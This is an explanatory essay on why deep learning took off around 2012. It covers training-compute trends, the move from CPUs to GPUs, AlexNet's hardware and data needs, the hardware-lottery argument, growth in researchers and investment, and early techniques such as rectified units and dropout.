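Training compute can grow because chips get cheaper for the same performance or because developers spend more. For the kinds of GPU common in machine learning, Epoch AI found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of the final training run grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2022.

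Multiplying these rates gives 4.5-fold growth a year, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found. Epoch AI calculated the costs from compute estimates and chip prices, so the match is not independent confirmation. Over six years, cheaper chips would have raised training compute about 7-fold, and higher spending about 1,000-fold. Before 2010, compute grew about as fast as chips improved, which suggests that the typical budget for a training run had barely changed in decades.

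The trend in GPU prices leaves out the large, one-time gain in speed per dollar that researchers got by moving from CPUs to GPUs. Many switched around 2010, so some of the early growth in compute that looks like higher spending may have come from that gain.

More spending can buy more chips, or more time on the same chips. By OpenAI's figures, the translation network that Sutskever and colleagues built at Google in 2014 used four times as many GPUs as AlexNet, each 2.2 times as fast, for 1.8 times as long, and so about 16 times as much compute. For large systems since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth.

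Part of the growth in compute came from new ideas for training one network on many chips, so money alone could not have produced all of it. According to OpenAI, few laboratories in 2012 had the software to train one network on many GPUs, and most results up to 2014 used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but dividing the training examples among still more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found other ways to split the work. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, counts 800 GPUs for one Google project in 2016 and 16,384 for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

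Spending still drives most of the growth. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs can keep growing 5-fold a year only if they last longer or use a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they will reach about nine months, because beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

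### Did compute growth come before or after success?

If the trend from before 2010 had continued, a typical notable system in September 2012 would have used about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations for training. AlexNet used roughly 800 times as many. At the old rate, typical systems would have needed another 17 years to reach AlexNet's level. This comparison is rough because individual systems vary widely around the trend, but it suggests that the faster growth after 2010 helped neural networks win the ImageNet competition in 2012.

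That early growth needed little money, since AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI's 2024 update suggests that experiments in the early 2010s were small compared with the compute already available. Developers who saw that bigger networks worked better could therefore scale up quickly, until training runs reached about 10²² operations and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the rapid growth after 2010 and the slowdown around 2018.

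The very large systems appeared in late 2015, three years after AlexNet and four years after Microsoft's first large speech network. Sevilla and colleagues attribute them to a sharp change in funding, as large companies began to pay for much bigger training runs. These companies had already seen neural networks succeed, and that success probably caused much of the growth in compute at this stage.

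It is less clear whether early successes or faster compute growth came first between 2009 and 2012. Speech researchers were already turning to deep networks in 2009, so early successes may also have encouraged the first acceleration. The compute data can't settle this because they don't show exactly when the growth rate changed.

Between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for image systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, so slower growth in compute probably doesn't explain why translation changed later than image recognition. The best image systems also didn't always use the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2014, needed only about three times as much compute as AlexNet, while VGG, a rival design published the same month, needed more than twenty times as much as AlexNet.

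## Could neural networks have won without graphics processors and large datasets?

Neural networks could probably have won the ImageNet challenge without GPUs, but only if a company with thousands of ordinary processors had trained them. On one ordinary processor, AlexNet would have taken between four months and two years to train. Large labelled datasets mattered about as much as GPUs for recognising photographs, but in speech recognition, researchers had enough data years before deep networks took over.

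### Why GPUs suit neural networks

GPUs were originally designed to draw video game scenes by applying the same short calculation to many pixels. Training a neural network is similar work. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units feeds another layer of 1,000, and the network processes 128 pictures at a time. Computing the second layer's totals means multiplying a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights by a 1,000 × 128 table of outputs. This takes 128 million multiplications, but none of the 128,000 totals depends on another, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. It can also fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all 128 pictures, which saves time because fetching a number often takes longer than multiplying it.

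An ordinary processor (CPU) uses much of its area for storing recent data and managing complicated programs, whereas a GPU uses more of it for arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used a graphics card with 240 simple cores. Moving data between the card and the rest of the computer was slow. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5 per cent of that time was calculation and the rest was moving numbers in and out. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent it training examples in large batches.

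Convolutional networks need one more step, because they slide a small set of weights across an image. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) turned this operation into a matrix multiplication as well. Its program copies each patch of the image into a row of a large table, then multiplies the table by the weights. Caffe, a deep learning program that many researchers later used, works the same way, according to BAIR's *Caffeinated Convolution*.

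Before 2007, programmers had to write such calculations as drawing instructions for the graphics card. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) stored numbers as the colours of pixels and had the card draw triangles whose colours were the answers. While drawing one pixel, the card couldn't use the result for its neighbour, so adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. Even a small network needed about twenty different drawing programs. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming language similar to C, which let researchers write general parallel programs for its cards.

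### From small gains to winning contests

The first GPU programs were not much faster than good CPU programs. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast on a GPU as with their basic CPU program. But Intel's library of optimised routines made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, and with 200 hidden units the CPU was faster than the GPU. In the 2006 test of convolutional networks, the GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU program, while rewriting the CPU program alone made it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. Dean mentions a nearly twentyfold gain on one neural network algorithm in 2004, so the figures from this period vary a lot.

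The gains grew once researchers had CUDA and newer cards. Raina and colleagues trained the kind of layer-by-layer network that Hinton's programme had developed. Their GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as both cores of a CPU running optimised code, with the largest gains on the largest networks. A network with 45 million weights took 29 minutes to learn from a million examples, compared with more than a day on the CPU. Earlier published networks of this type had fewer than four million weights. In the same year, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported a roughly hundredfold gain for convolutional networks.

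Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came closest to testing whether compute alone was enough in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used ordinary backpropagation to train plain networks, without convolution or layer-by-layer pretraining, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They created more examples by repeatedly distorting the 60,000 training images slightly. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record, set by a more complicated method.

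Four digits is a tiny margin, but the experiment shows that a very simple method could match the best ones if it had enough compute. Training took nearly five days on a GPU that ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as a CPU. It would have taken about six months on the CPU, which helps explain why nobody had tried it. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than in algorithms. But such a large network would probably have overfitted without the distorted images, which were an older idea.

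The same laboratory then applied GPUs to convolutional networks. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported that their program ran 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU version. The group won a contest in reading Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and one in recognising traffic signs that August. Its network made half as many errors as people on the traffic signs, according to *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012). By September 2012 the group had won two more contests, in image segmentation and in finding dividing cells in pictures of breast tissue, according to its own account in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*. AlexNet was the first GPU network to win a contest with a thousand categories of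 ordinary photographs, though GPU networks had already won other vision contests.

### AlexNet's hardware

AlexNet had 60 million weights and ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each at launch. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that training took five to six days, using photographs shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. The network needed two cards because it did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. Each card held half of most layers, and the halves exchanged data only at certain points.

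The contest entry that was trained on the supplied pictures averaged the answers of five such networks, so training took about four weeks on one machine with two cards. A single network's error rate of 18.2 per cent would still have easily beaten the runner-up's 26.2 per cent. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tried a version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, which needed only one card and had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. Neural networks could therefore have won the 2012 contest with about a tenth of the compute used for the five networks.

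### Did neural networks win a hardware lottery?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but CPUs were slow at large matrix multiplications because they passed data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Engineers built special parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them to pay for new generations. GPUs had a mass market because people wanted them for games.

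The experiment by Steinkraus and colleagues in 2005 supports this argument. They considered several methods for their GPU program and rejected support vector machines, hidden Markov models, decision trees and others because these fetched data from memory too often. Neural networks suited the GPU well. Support vector machines and hidden Markov models were central to the image and speech systems that deep learning later replaced. Raina and colleagues used a GPU to speed up sparse coding, which describes an image as a combination of a few learned patterns. It ran 5 to 15 times as fast, a much smaller gain than their best result for neural networks. A form of sparse coding won the first ImageNet challenge, before deep learning took over.

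But the available hardware had favoured the older methods for many years before programmable GPUs arrived, even if GPUs may have given neural networks an unfair advantage later. Raina and colleagues point out that researchers could easily spread a linear support vector machine across several CPU cores, because each core could process its own share of the examples. Neural networks were harder to split this way, since each change to the weights depended on the previous one.

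Neural networks had also succeeded on tasks small enough for CPUs. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) recounts that banks used them in the 1990s to read handwritten digits on cheques. Convolutional networks made 40 errors on the MNIST test in 2003 and 39 in 2006, before CUDA was released. These results suggest that the method already had strengths and that GPUs let researchers apply it to larger problems.

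Hooker gives newer examples of ideas that suit GPUs badly. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from a network, but GPUs gain little speed from the scattered gaps this leaves. Hardware clearly held these ideas back. It is less clear that a better idea lost because of it, since nobody knows how good capsule networks would have become on chips that suited them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

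The same uncertainty applies to 2012. A fair test would give the older vision methods a chip designed for them, with as much money and programming effort as neural networks received. Until somebody runs that test, the hardware lottery explains the timing of neural networks' success better than its cause.

Chance also played a smaller part once neural networks had won, because chipmakers began to design for them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware as well as be limited by it. Dean explains, for example, that Google's first tensor processing unit used low-precision arithmetic because neural networks tolerate it well. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), concentrating on what runs well on existing chips sped up deep learning in AlexNet's time, but it could now lock the field into transformers and lead it to neglect alternatives such as text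 diffusion, which writes a passage by repeatedly refining all of it.

### Was labelled data the missing ingredient?

Parloff writes that labelled data was the one piece still missing after GPUs arrived. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that until recently most sets of labelled images had contained only tens of thousands. Even with 1.2 million photographs, their network, AlexNet, overfitted badly until they added countermeasures. They cropped and mirrored the photographs at random, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, which switches off half of a layer's units at random during training.

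AlexNet had about 50 weights for each ImageNet photograph and would have had about 5,200 for each of PASCAL VOC's 11,540 training photographs. Trained on those photographs alone, it would almost certainly have overfitted and would probably have lost PASCAL's classification contest. Detection is harder to predict, because each photograph contains many regions that a network could learn from. R-CNN beat the older detectors on PASCAL, but it had first trained on ImageNet.

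A smaller network might have done better than AlexNet on so little data. The nearest comparison is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues' GPU network had an error rate of 19.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, only slightly below the previous record of 20.4 per cent. By March 2012 the group had reduced this to 11.2 per cent. Neural networks could therefore make large gains without millions of pictures. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures per category, whereas PASCAL had roughly 600, and its scenes were more varied and often contained several objects.

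Training images need to be varied as well as numerous. NORB, another dataset that Cireşan and colleagues used, contains many pictures of each object but only five objects per category for training. Their networks soon made no errors on those objects but did much worse on new ones. ImageNet had many different objects in each category, photographed by many different people.

ImageNet helped older systems as well as neural networks, since both trained on the same pictures. In speech recognition, a shortage of data can't explain when neural networks succeeded, because IBM's older type of system had learned from far more speech in 2004 than Microsoft's deep network had in 2011. Speech researchers in 2004 lacked fast enough chips, knowledge of how to train deep networks, or both.

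In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013), Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury credit the recent success of neural networks to more computing power, more data, better software and better ways of setting the initial weights. They also say that networks learn much faster with rectified linear units, which replace the old squashing formula with one that outputs zero whenever a unit's total input is negative. Researchers could have adopted the better initial weights and the new units in the 1990s, because neither required a faster computer.

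Ideas, data and compute also affected one another. Researchers later found that when they had plenty of labelled data, they didn't need layer-by-layer pretraining, because random initial weights of the right size worked just as well. Deng and colleagues explain that training was so slow at first, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to learn which parts of the method mattered. Faster chips would have helped researchers discover sooner that a simpler method was enough.

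### How long would ordinary processors have taken?

AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days to train. Cireşan and colleagues measured a speedup of 10 to 60 times over a CPU, using GPUs of the same generation. At that ratio, training AlexNet on a single CPU would have taken 110 to 660 days. The higher figure is more likely because GPUs speed up large networks the most, though a better CPU program might have cut the time by half or more.

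Cireşan and colleagues also wrote in 2010 that CPU cores had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested networks on MNIST, around 1998. If CPUs improved steadily in between, they were about 3.5 times slower in 2005 than in 2010. The table uses these figures to estimate the training times. The second column of times is for the version with half as many filters.

| Hardware | AlexNet | Half as many filters |
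|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, 2012 | 5 to 6 days | About 3 days |
| One CPU, around 2010 | 4 months to 2 years | 2 to 12 months |
| One CPU, 2005 | 1 to 6 years | 7 months to 3.5 years |
| One CPU, 1998 | 6 to 36 years | 3 to 20 years |

A very patient team could have trained the smaller network in 2005, and it would have beaten the older methods by about seven points on the 2012 test. But ImageNet did not exist until 2009, and the team would have had to get the design right almost on the first try. On the NORB test, Cireşan and colleagues trained one network design 100 times from different starting weights to see how much the results varied. At about three hours per run, all 100 took 12 days on a GPU and would have taken two years on a CPU.

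In 2012, a large company could use many CPUs at once instead of graphics processors. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 Google computers with 16,000 cores in total. This took three days, or 48,000 core-days, many times what AlexNet would have needed on CPUs. Splitting the training across computers had been difficult because they had to keep exchanging their changes to the weights. Google's software let each copy of the network use slightly outdated weights, and training still succeeded.

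Google had enough CPUs to train a network like AlexNet in 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge. Without GPUs, a company might have won the challenge with a neural network one to three years later. A university laboratory with a few computers would have waited much longer, because CPUs improving at their 1998 to 2010 pace would have taken nine years to become 10 times as fast and about sixteen to become 60 times as fast. Progress after the first win would also have been slower, because each experiment would have cost far more.

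Chips and data don't explain the last part of the delay. By July 2011, Cireşan and colleagues were already using the same model of graphics card that AlexNet was later trained on, and the ImageNet pictures had been available for two years. Someone could have won the 2011 ImageNet contest with a network like AlexNet, but no team entered a deep network that year.

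## How much did research labour and investment grow after 2012?

Between 2012 and 2019, attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, grew by 34 per cent a year, compared with 11 per cent a year from 2010 to 2012. Most of the new attendees arrived too late to have contributed to the first successes of deep networks in speech and image recognition, though they may have helped to sustain later progress. Submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, grew by only about 5 per cent a year from 2005 to 2014, by which time the winning error rate in the ImageNet challenge had already fallen by three-quarters.

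### Papers, conferences and code

The attendance figures in the table come from NeurIPS (2025). The CVPR figures up to 2025 come from MyHuiban, a website that collects conference statistics, and the 2026 figure comes from CVPR (2026). The MyHuiban figures match the official numbers from the IEEE Computer Society for 2019 and from CVPR (2025). The investment totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and combine private funding, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

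| Year | Papers submitted to CVPR | NeurIPS attendance | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,160 | | |
| 2009 | 1,464 | | |
| 2010 | | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | | 1,452 | |
| 2012 | | 1,676 | |
| 2013 | | 1,994 | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 1,807 | 2,581 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 2,123 | 3,852 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 2,145 | 5,231 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 2,620 | 8,008 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 3,303 | 8,648 | 79.6 |
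| 2019 | 5,160 | 13,000 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 6,656 | 22,823 (online) | 221.9 |
| 2025 | 13,008 | 26,382 | 581.7 |
| 2026 | 16,092 | | |

CVPR submissions grew by 24 per cent a year from 2014 to 2020, but most of that growth came after 2016. They rose by only 1 per cent in 2016 and then tripled over the next four years. Submissions to ICCV, another vision conference, which meets every two years, were also slow to grow. Paper Copilot lists 1,629 for 2013, 1,698 for 2015 and 2,143 for 2017.

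Growth has since slowed, to 16 per cent a year at CVPR from 2020 to 2026. Submissions to NeurIPS rose 18 per cent a year, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Attendance is a rougher measure than submissions because it depends on the venue and on whether people can take part online.

Broader counts give very different growth rates. Stanford HAI found about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of 9 per cent a year. From 2011 to 2025, the number of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from 1,549 to 5.6 million, or about 80 per cent a year. Many of those projects are personal experiments that attract little attention, while the publications include much work unrelated to deep learning. The conference figures fall between these two rates and more closely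 reflect the research that reduced error rates.

None of these series counts people directly. Submissions grow at the same rate as the number of researchers only if team sizes and papers per person stay constant. LatticeFlow's *CVPR24 in numbers* (2024) reports 8,457 authors for the 2023 conference. The most common team size was five in both 2023 and 2024, but it may well have changed over longer periods.

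### Companies, start-ups and universities

Some companies were interested in deep networks before 2012. Microsoft's speech researchers invited Hinton to visit in 2009, and Google founded its deep learning group, Google Brain, around 2011. But Parloff writes that the ImageNet result set off a hiring race. Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever by buying their small company, DNNresearch. Facebook hired LeCun, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google Brain. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. Google had two deep learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by 2016.

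Company spending on AI soon exceeded some public budgets. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, while the European Union planned to spend $1.2 billion on AI in 2021. Koch and Peterson put the US government's spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion for Google, Microsoft and Meta together.

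Start-up funding grew quickly too. Parloff cites 21 funding rounds for AI start-ups in the second quarter of 2011 and 121 in the same quarter of 2016. Investors put in more than $7.5 billion over those five years, over $6 billion of it from 2014 onwards. That leaves roughly $1.5 billion for the two and a half years before 2014, whereas Stanford HAI's total for 2013 alone is $14.6 billion, probably mainly because it covers more kinds of deals and companies.

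The corporate investment shown in the table grew by 39 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019, but it is a poor measure of research spending because it includes mergers and acquisitions, which made up $214 billion of the $582 billion total in 2025. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and does not necessarily fund any new research.

Companies also came to dominate the most advanced work. Brookings reports that they built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading system 26 per cent of the time in 2013 and 90 per cent in 2022. Yet they produced only 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so counting papers gives little weight to the laboratories that set most of the benchmark records. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) notes that papers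 with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others.

Many of the researchers in these companies came from universities. In North America, 21 per cent of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. The number of AI professors whom companies hired away also rose eightfold from 2006. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* notes that the response rate of the survey behind the doctorate figures has varied between 61 and 83 per cent. A rise from the lowest rate to the highest would make the number of graduates appear to grow by 36 per cent, but it should affect the percentage entering industry much less.

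A professor's move from a university to Google may increase research input even though the number of AI researchers stays the same, because companies have much more computing power. In 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, but in recent years the platform has met only a fifth of that demand.

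*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimates that a competitive industry using deep learning for research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research is now. The estimate uses data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. If it is right, counting only researchers misses a larger share of research input in deep learning than in most other fields.

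### Did the new researchers arrive before the first successes?

Deep networks made their first large gains in speech recognition between 2009 and 2011 and in image recognition in 2012. NeurIPS attendance rose by 7 per cent in 2011 and 15 per cent in 2012. The 2012 conference was in December, about two months after the ImageNet result, so some people may have attended because of it.

In computer vision, a rise in the number of researchers can't explain the speed-up. The CVPR conference received 23 per cent more submissions in 2014 than in 2009. The ImageNet error rate fell fastest from 2012 to 2015. Submissions grew by about a third a year only after 2016, when progress on ImageNet had already slowed, though the test's own limits may have contributed to that slowdown.

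Conference submissions lag behind hiring because new researchers need time to learn. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2013 because of AlexNet might submit a first paper in 2015 and several more over the next three years. This delay may partly explain why submissions rose steeply after 2016. The delay does not affect the conclusion about 2012, because students who entered the field in response to AlexNet could not have caused its success.

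Earlier growth in the number of researchers could still have contributed to the speed-up. Submissions to CVPR grew by 8.6 per cent a year between 1997 and 2009, faster than in the next five years. Computer vision researchers also built ImageNet, which AlexNet needed. But AlexNet came from Hinton's group, which was outside mainstream computer vision.

Growth in the number of researchers could have contributed more to the change in machine translation, because by 2016, when Google introduced its neural system, attendance at NeurIPS had tripled since 2012 and companies were spending heavily on deep learning. But the first competitive translation networks, published in 2014, needed only two teams of three people.

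### How many people worked on deep networks before 2012?

The groups behind the early results give a rough idea of how many people worked on deep networks. They included Hinton's group in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, LeCun's in New York, Ng's at Stanford, one in Bonn and one in Lugano. Microsoft, Google and IBM also had speech groups that used deep networks. If each of these nine groups had 5 to 15 people working on deep networks, the total was between 45 and 135. Including less prominent groups might double or triple that, to roughly 90 to 400.

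The upper figure is more than a quarter of NeurIPS attendance in 2011. That seems high for a method on which work had recently been hard to publish, though many speech and vision researchers went to other conferences. A reasonable estimate is a few hundred people at most, excluding the many others who used small neural networks as a routine tool.

### New researchers or people who changed methods?

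So few people worked on deep networks before 2012 that the growth in their number looks enormous, even if most of the later researchers were already in the field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers in 2012, of whom 20 use deep networks. The field grows by 5 per cent a year until 2016, when 80 per cent of its researchers use deep networks, and the error rate falls by a third each year. The last column gives the naive estimate of *r*, using the inverse of the error rate as the level of technology.

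| Who counts | 2012 | 2016 | Growth per year | Naive estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field | 1,000 | 1,216 | 5% | 8.3 |
| Deep learning researchers only | 20 | 972 | 164% | 0.42 |

For the same progress, *r* is far above 1 or well below it, depending only on which researchers are counted. The number of deep learning researchers rises by 952, but the whole field gains only 216 people, so at least 736 of the additional deep learning researchers must hold positions that previously went to people using other methods. The count of all researchers in the field is still the better guide to why the whole field sped up.

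Many speech recognition researchers switched to deep networks from other methods, since Microsoft, Google and IBM already had speech groups when they adopted the technique. The same probably happened at first in image recognition, because most ImageNet entries used deep networks within a year of AlexNet, which left little time to train new people. The number of entries nearly tripled in that year while the whole field grew slowly, so effort moved into the contest.

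Across AI as a whole, however, researchers switching methods can't explain all the growth. Koch and Peterson estimate yearly publication rates for different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. The rate for deep learning began rising rapidly in 2013, while the rates for the main alternatives stayed roughly level. If researchers had only switched to deep learning, publications on the other methods should have fallen. Either newcomers wrote many of the additional deep learning papers, or they replaced researchers who had left the older methods. Existing researchers may also have published more.

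Only a third of the authors at CVPR in 2024 had also had a paper there in 2023, according to LatticeFlow. A share this low can arise without any newcomers, because the conference rejects about three-quarters of submissions. If the same people each submitted one paper every year, and each paper had a 26 per cent chance of acceptance, only 26 per cent of one year's authors would have had a paper accepted the year before.

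### Research narrowed onto one approach

Koch and Peterson call AI research after 2012 a monoculture, in which researchers concentrated on building ever larger deep networks. They partly blame benchmarks. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. Companies had a similar incentive to avoid risk. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing was "the path of least resistance" because some improvement was guaranteed, whereas a new idea might never come.

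Joel Klinger and colleagues raised the same concern in 2020 in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* According to Brookings, they found that company researchers tend to concentrate on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, at the expense of work on AI's social and ethical effects and on uses such as health care. This matters more now that companies build nearly all the largest models.

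The narrowing was mostly relative, since research on other methods stayed about level while deep learning grew. It could still reduce how much additional researchers contribute. When many teams make similar changes to the same system, they duplicate each other's work, which lowers λ in the idea production function. A smaller share of researchers is also looking for an approach that might eventually replace deep learning.

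But sharing one approach also helps ideas spread between fields. Microsoft's record-setting 2016 speech recogniser, for example, used residual networks, which came from image recognition. A speech group could not have borrowed as easily from a vision system that used SIFT features and support vector machines. Nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same effort, so it is hard to say whether the narrowing slowed progress overall.

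### Benchmarks and shared software

Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with helping the field absorb new people quickly. DARPA ran its first benchmark contest for speech recognition in 1987. BBN's statistical system narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon University's system of hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical system won clearly. DARPA required the teams to share their methods, so a losing team could adopt the winner's ideas in time for the next contest.

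A benchmark gives newcomers a defined problem, ready-made data and a score that anybody can understand, so they can show that an idea works without first mastering decades of theory or winning over senior researchers. This was especially useful in deep learning, where researchers had little theory for predicting which network would perform best.

Free software made it even easier to enter the field. Parloff mentions Caffe, Google's TensorFlow and Amazon's DSSTNE, as well as the custom of posting papers online before peer review. In programs such as TensorFlow, a researcher describes the network, and the software computes the derivatives for backpropagation and runs the calculations on a GPU. Students no longer had to write their own GPU code, and those without a suitable chip could rent one from a cloud service. By 2016 a newcomer could often download a leading image recognition network,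 run it and start changing it within days.

Google released TensorFlow in 2015, so it played no part in AlexNet's 2012 victory. Shared tools probably made researchers more productive in the years that followed, so they may account for some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of easy ideas.

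## Were the new techniques of 2012 to 2016 cheap to find?

Most of the new techniques took little work and computing to find, if one counts only the work that succeeded. Eighteen people wrote the seven papers behind rectified linear units, careful initial weights, dropout, Adam, batch normalisation, residual connections and attention. Most of these techniques take only a few lines of code, and one or two GPUs were enough to show that several of them worked. Including failed proposals may make the total effort ten or twenty times larger. Researchers could have tested some of the ideas in the 1990s, but networks were then too small for the ideas to matter much.

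### Vanishing gradients

Several of the techniques help with vanishing gradients. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by *y*(1 − *y*), the slope of the old squashing formula when the unit's output is *y*. This slope is at most 0.25, so the signal can shrink exponentially with depth, as Fleuret explains in *Parameter initialization*.

Suppose a network has 20 layers with one unit each, and every weight is 1. The table shows how much of the error signal remains as it travels down from the top.

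| Type of layer | Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squashing formula, output 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Squashing formula, output 0.9 | 0.09 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Rectified linear unit, positive total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual connection, layer's own slope 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Residual connection, layer's own slope −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

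With the old formula, the bottom layer receives at best about a trillionth of the signal, so its weights hardly change. Weights of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but weights that large tend to push outputs towards 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero.

A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, *x*), which has a slope of 1 when its total input *x* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The signal therefore passes unchanged through active units and stops at inactive ones. A residual connection adds a layer's input *x* to its output *F*(*x*), so the slope is 1 + *F*′(*x*) and the signal still gets through when *F*′(*x*) is close to zero. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) derives this result for whole networks.

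### Rectified units and initial weights

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that rectified units worked as well as or better than the hyperbolic tangent, an older S-shaped formula. Tóth's *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* reports error rates of 20.8 and 19.8 per cent on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising speech sounds. These results matched those of deep networks pretrained layer by layer, although Tóth did not use that step. Rectified units required little change to existing programs, since they replace one formula with a simpler one.

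Rectified units don't prevent vanishing gradients if the initial weights are the wrong size. Suppose each layer has *n* units and random weights with mean zero and variance *v*. Each unit adds up *n* products of a weight and an input, so the mean square of its total is *nv* times the mean square of the inputs. Rectification removes about half of this, leaving a factor of *nv*/2 per layer.

With 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 0.01 for the weights, the factor is 0.05. After 20 layers, the outputs are about 10⁻¹³ times their original size, and the gradients shrink just as much on the way down. The remedy is to make the factor equal to 1:

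$$\frac{nv}{2} = 1, \qquad v = \frac{2}{n}$$

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) gives a rule for the standard deviation of a network's initial weights, which is about 0.045 for 1,000 units. Glorot and Bengio had already derived a similar rule for S-shaped units in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). With 100,000 training pictures of simple shapes, their five-layer network had an error rate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for a support vector machine. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the initial weights.

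Researchers could also manage without a formula. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues tried different variances until a network learned, which usually took only a few attempts.

### Dropout

The same paper introduced dropout, a way to reduce overfitting. On every training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half. At test time all the units are active, and halving their outgoing weights keeps the totals about the same size as in training. Because any of the other units may be off during training, each unit learns a feature that is useful without depending on specific others. The final network also approximates the average of a huge number of networks that share weights.

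| Test | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, errors out of 10,000 | 160 | About 110 |
| TIMIT speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Reuters news topics | 31.1% | 29.6% |
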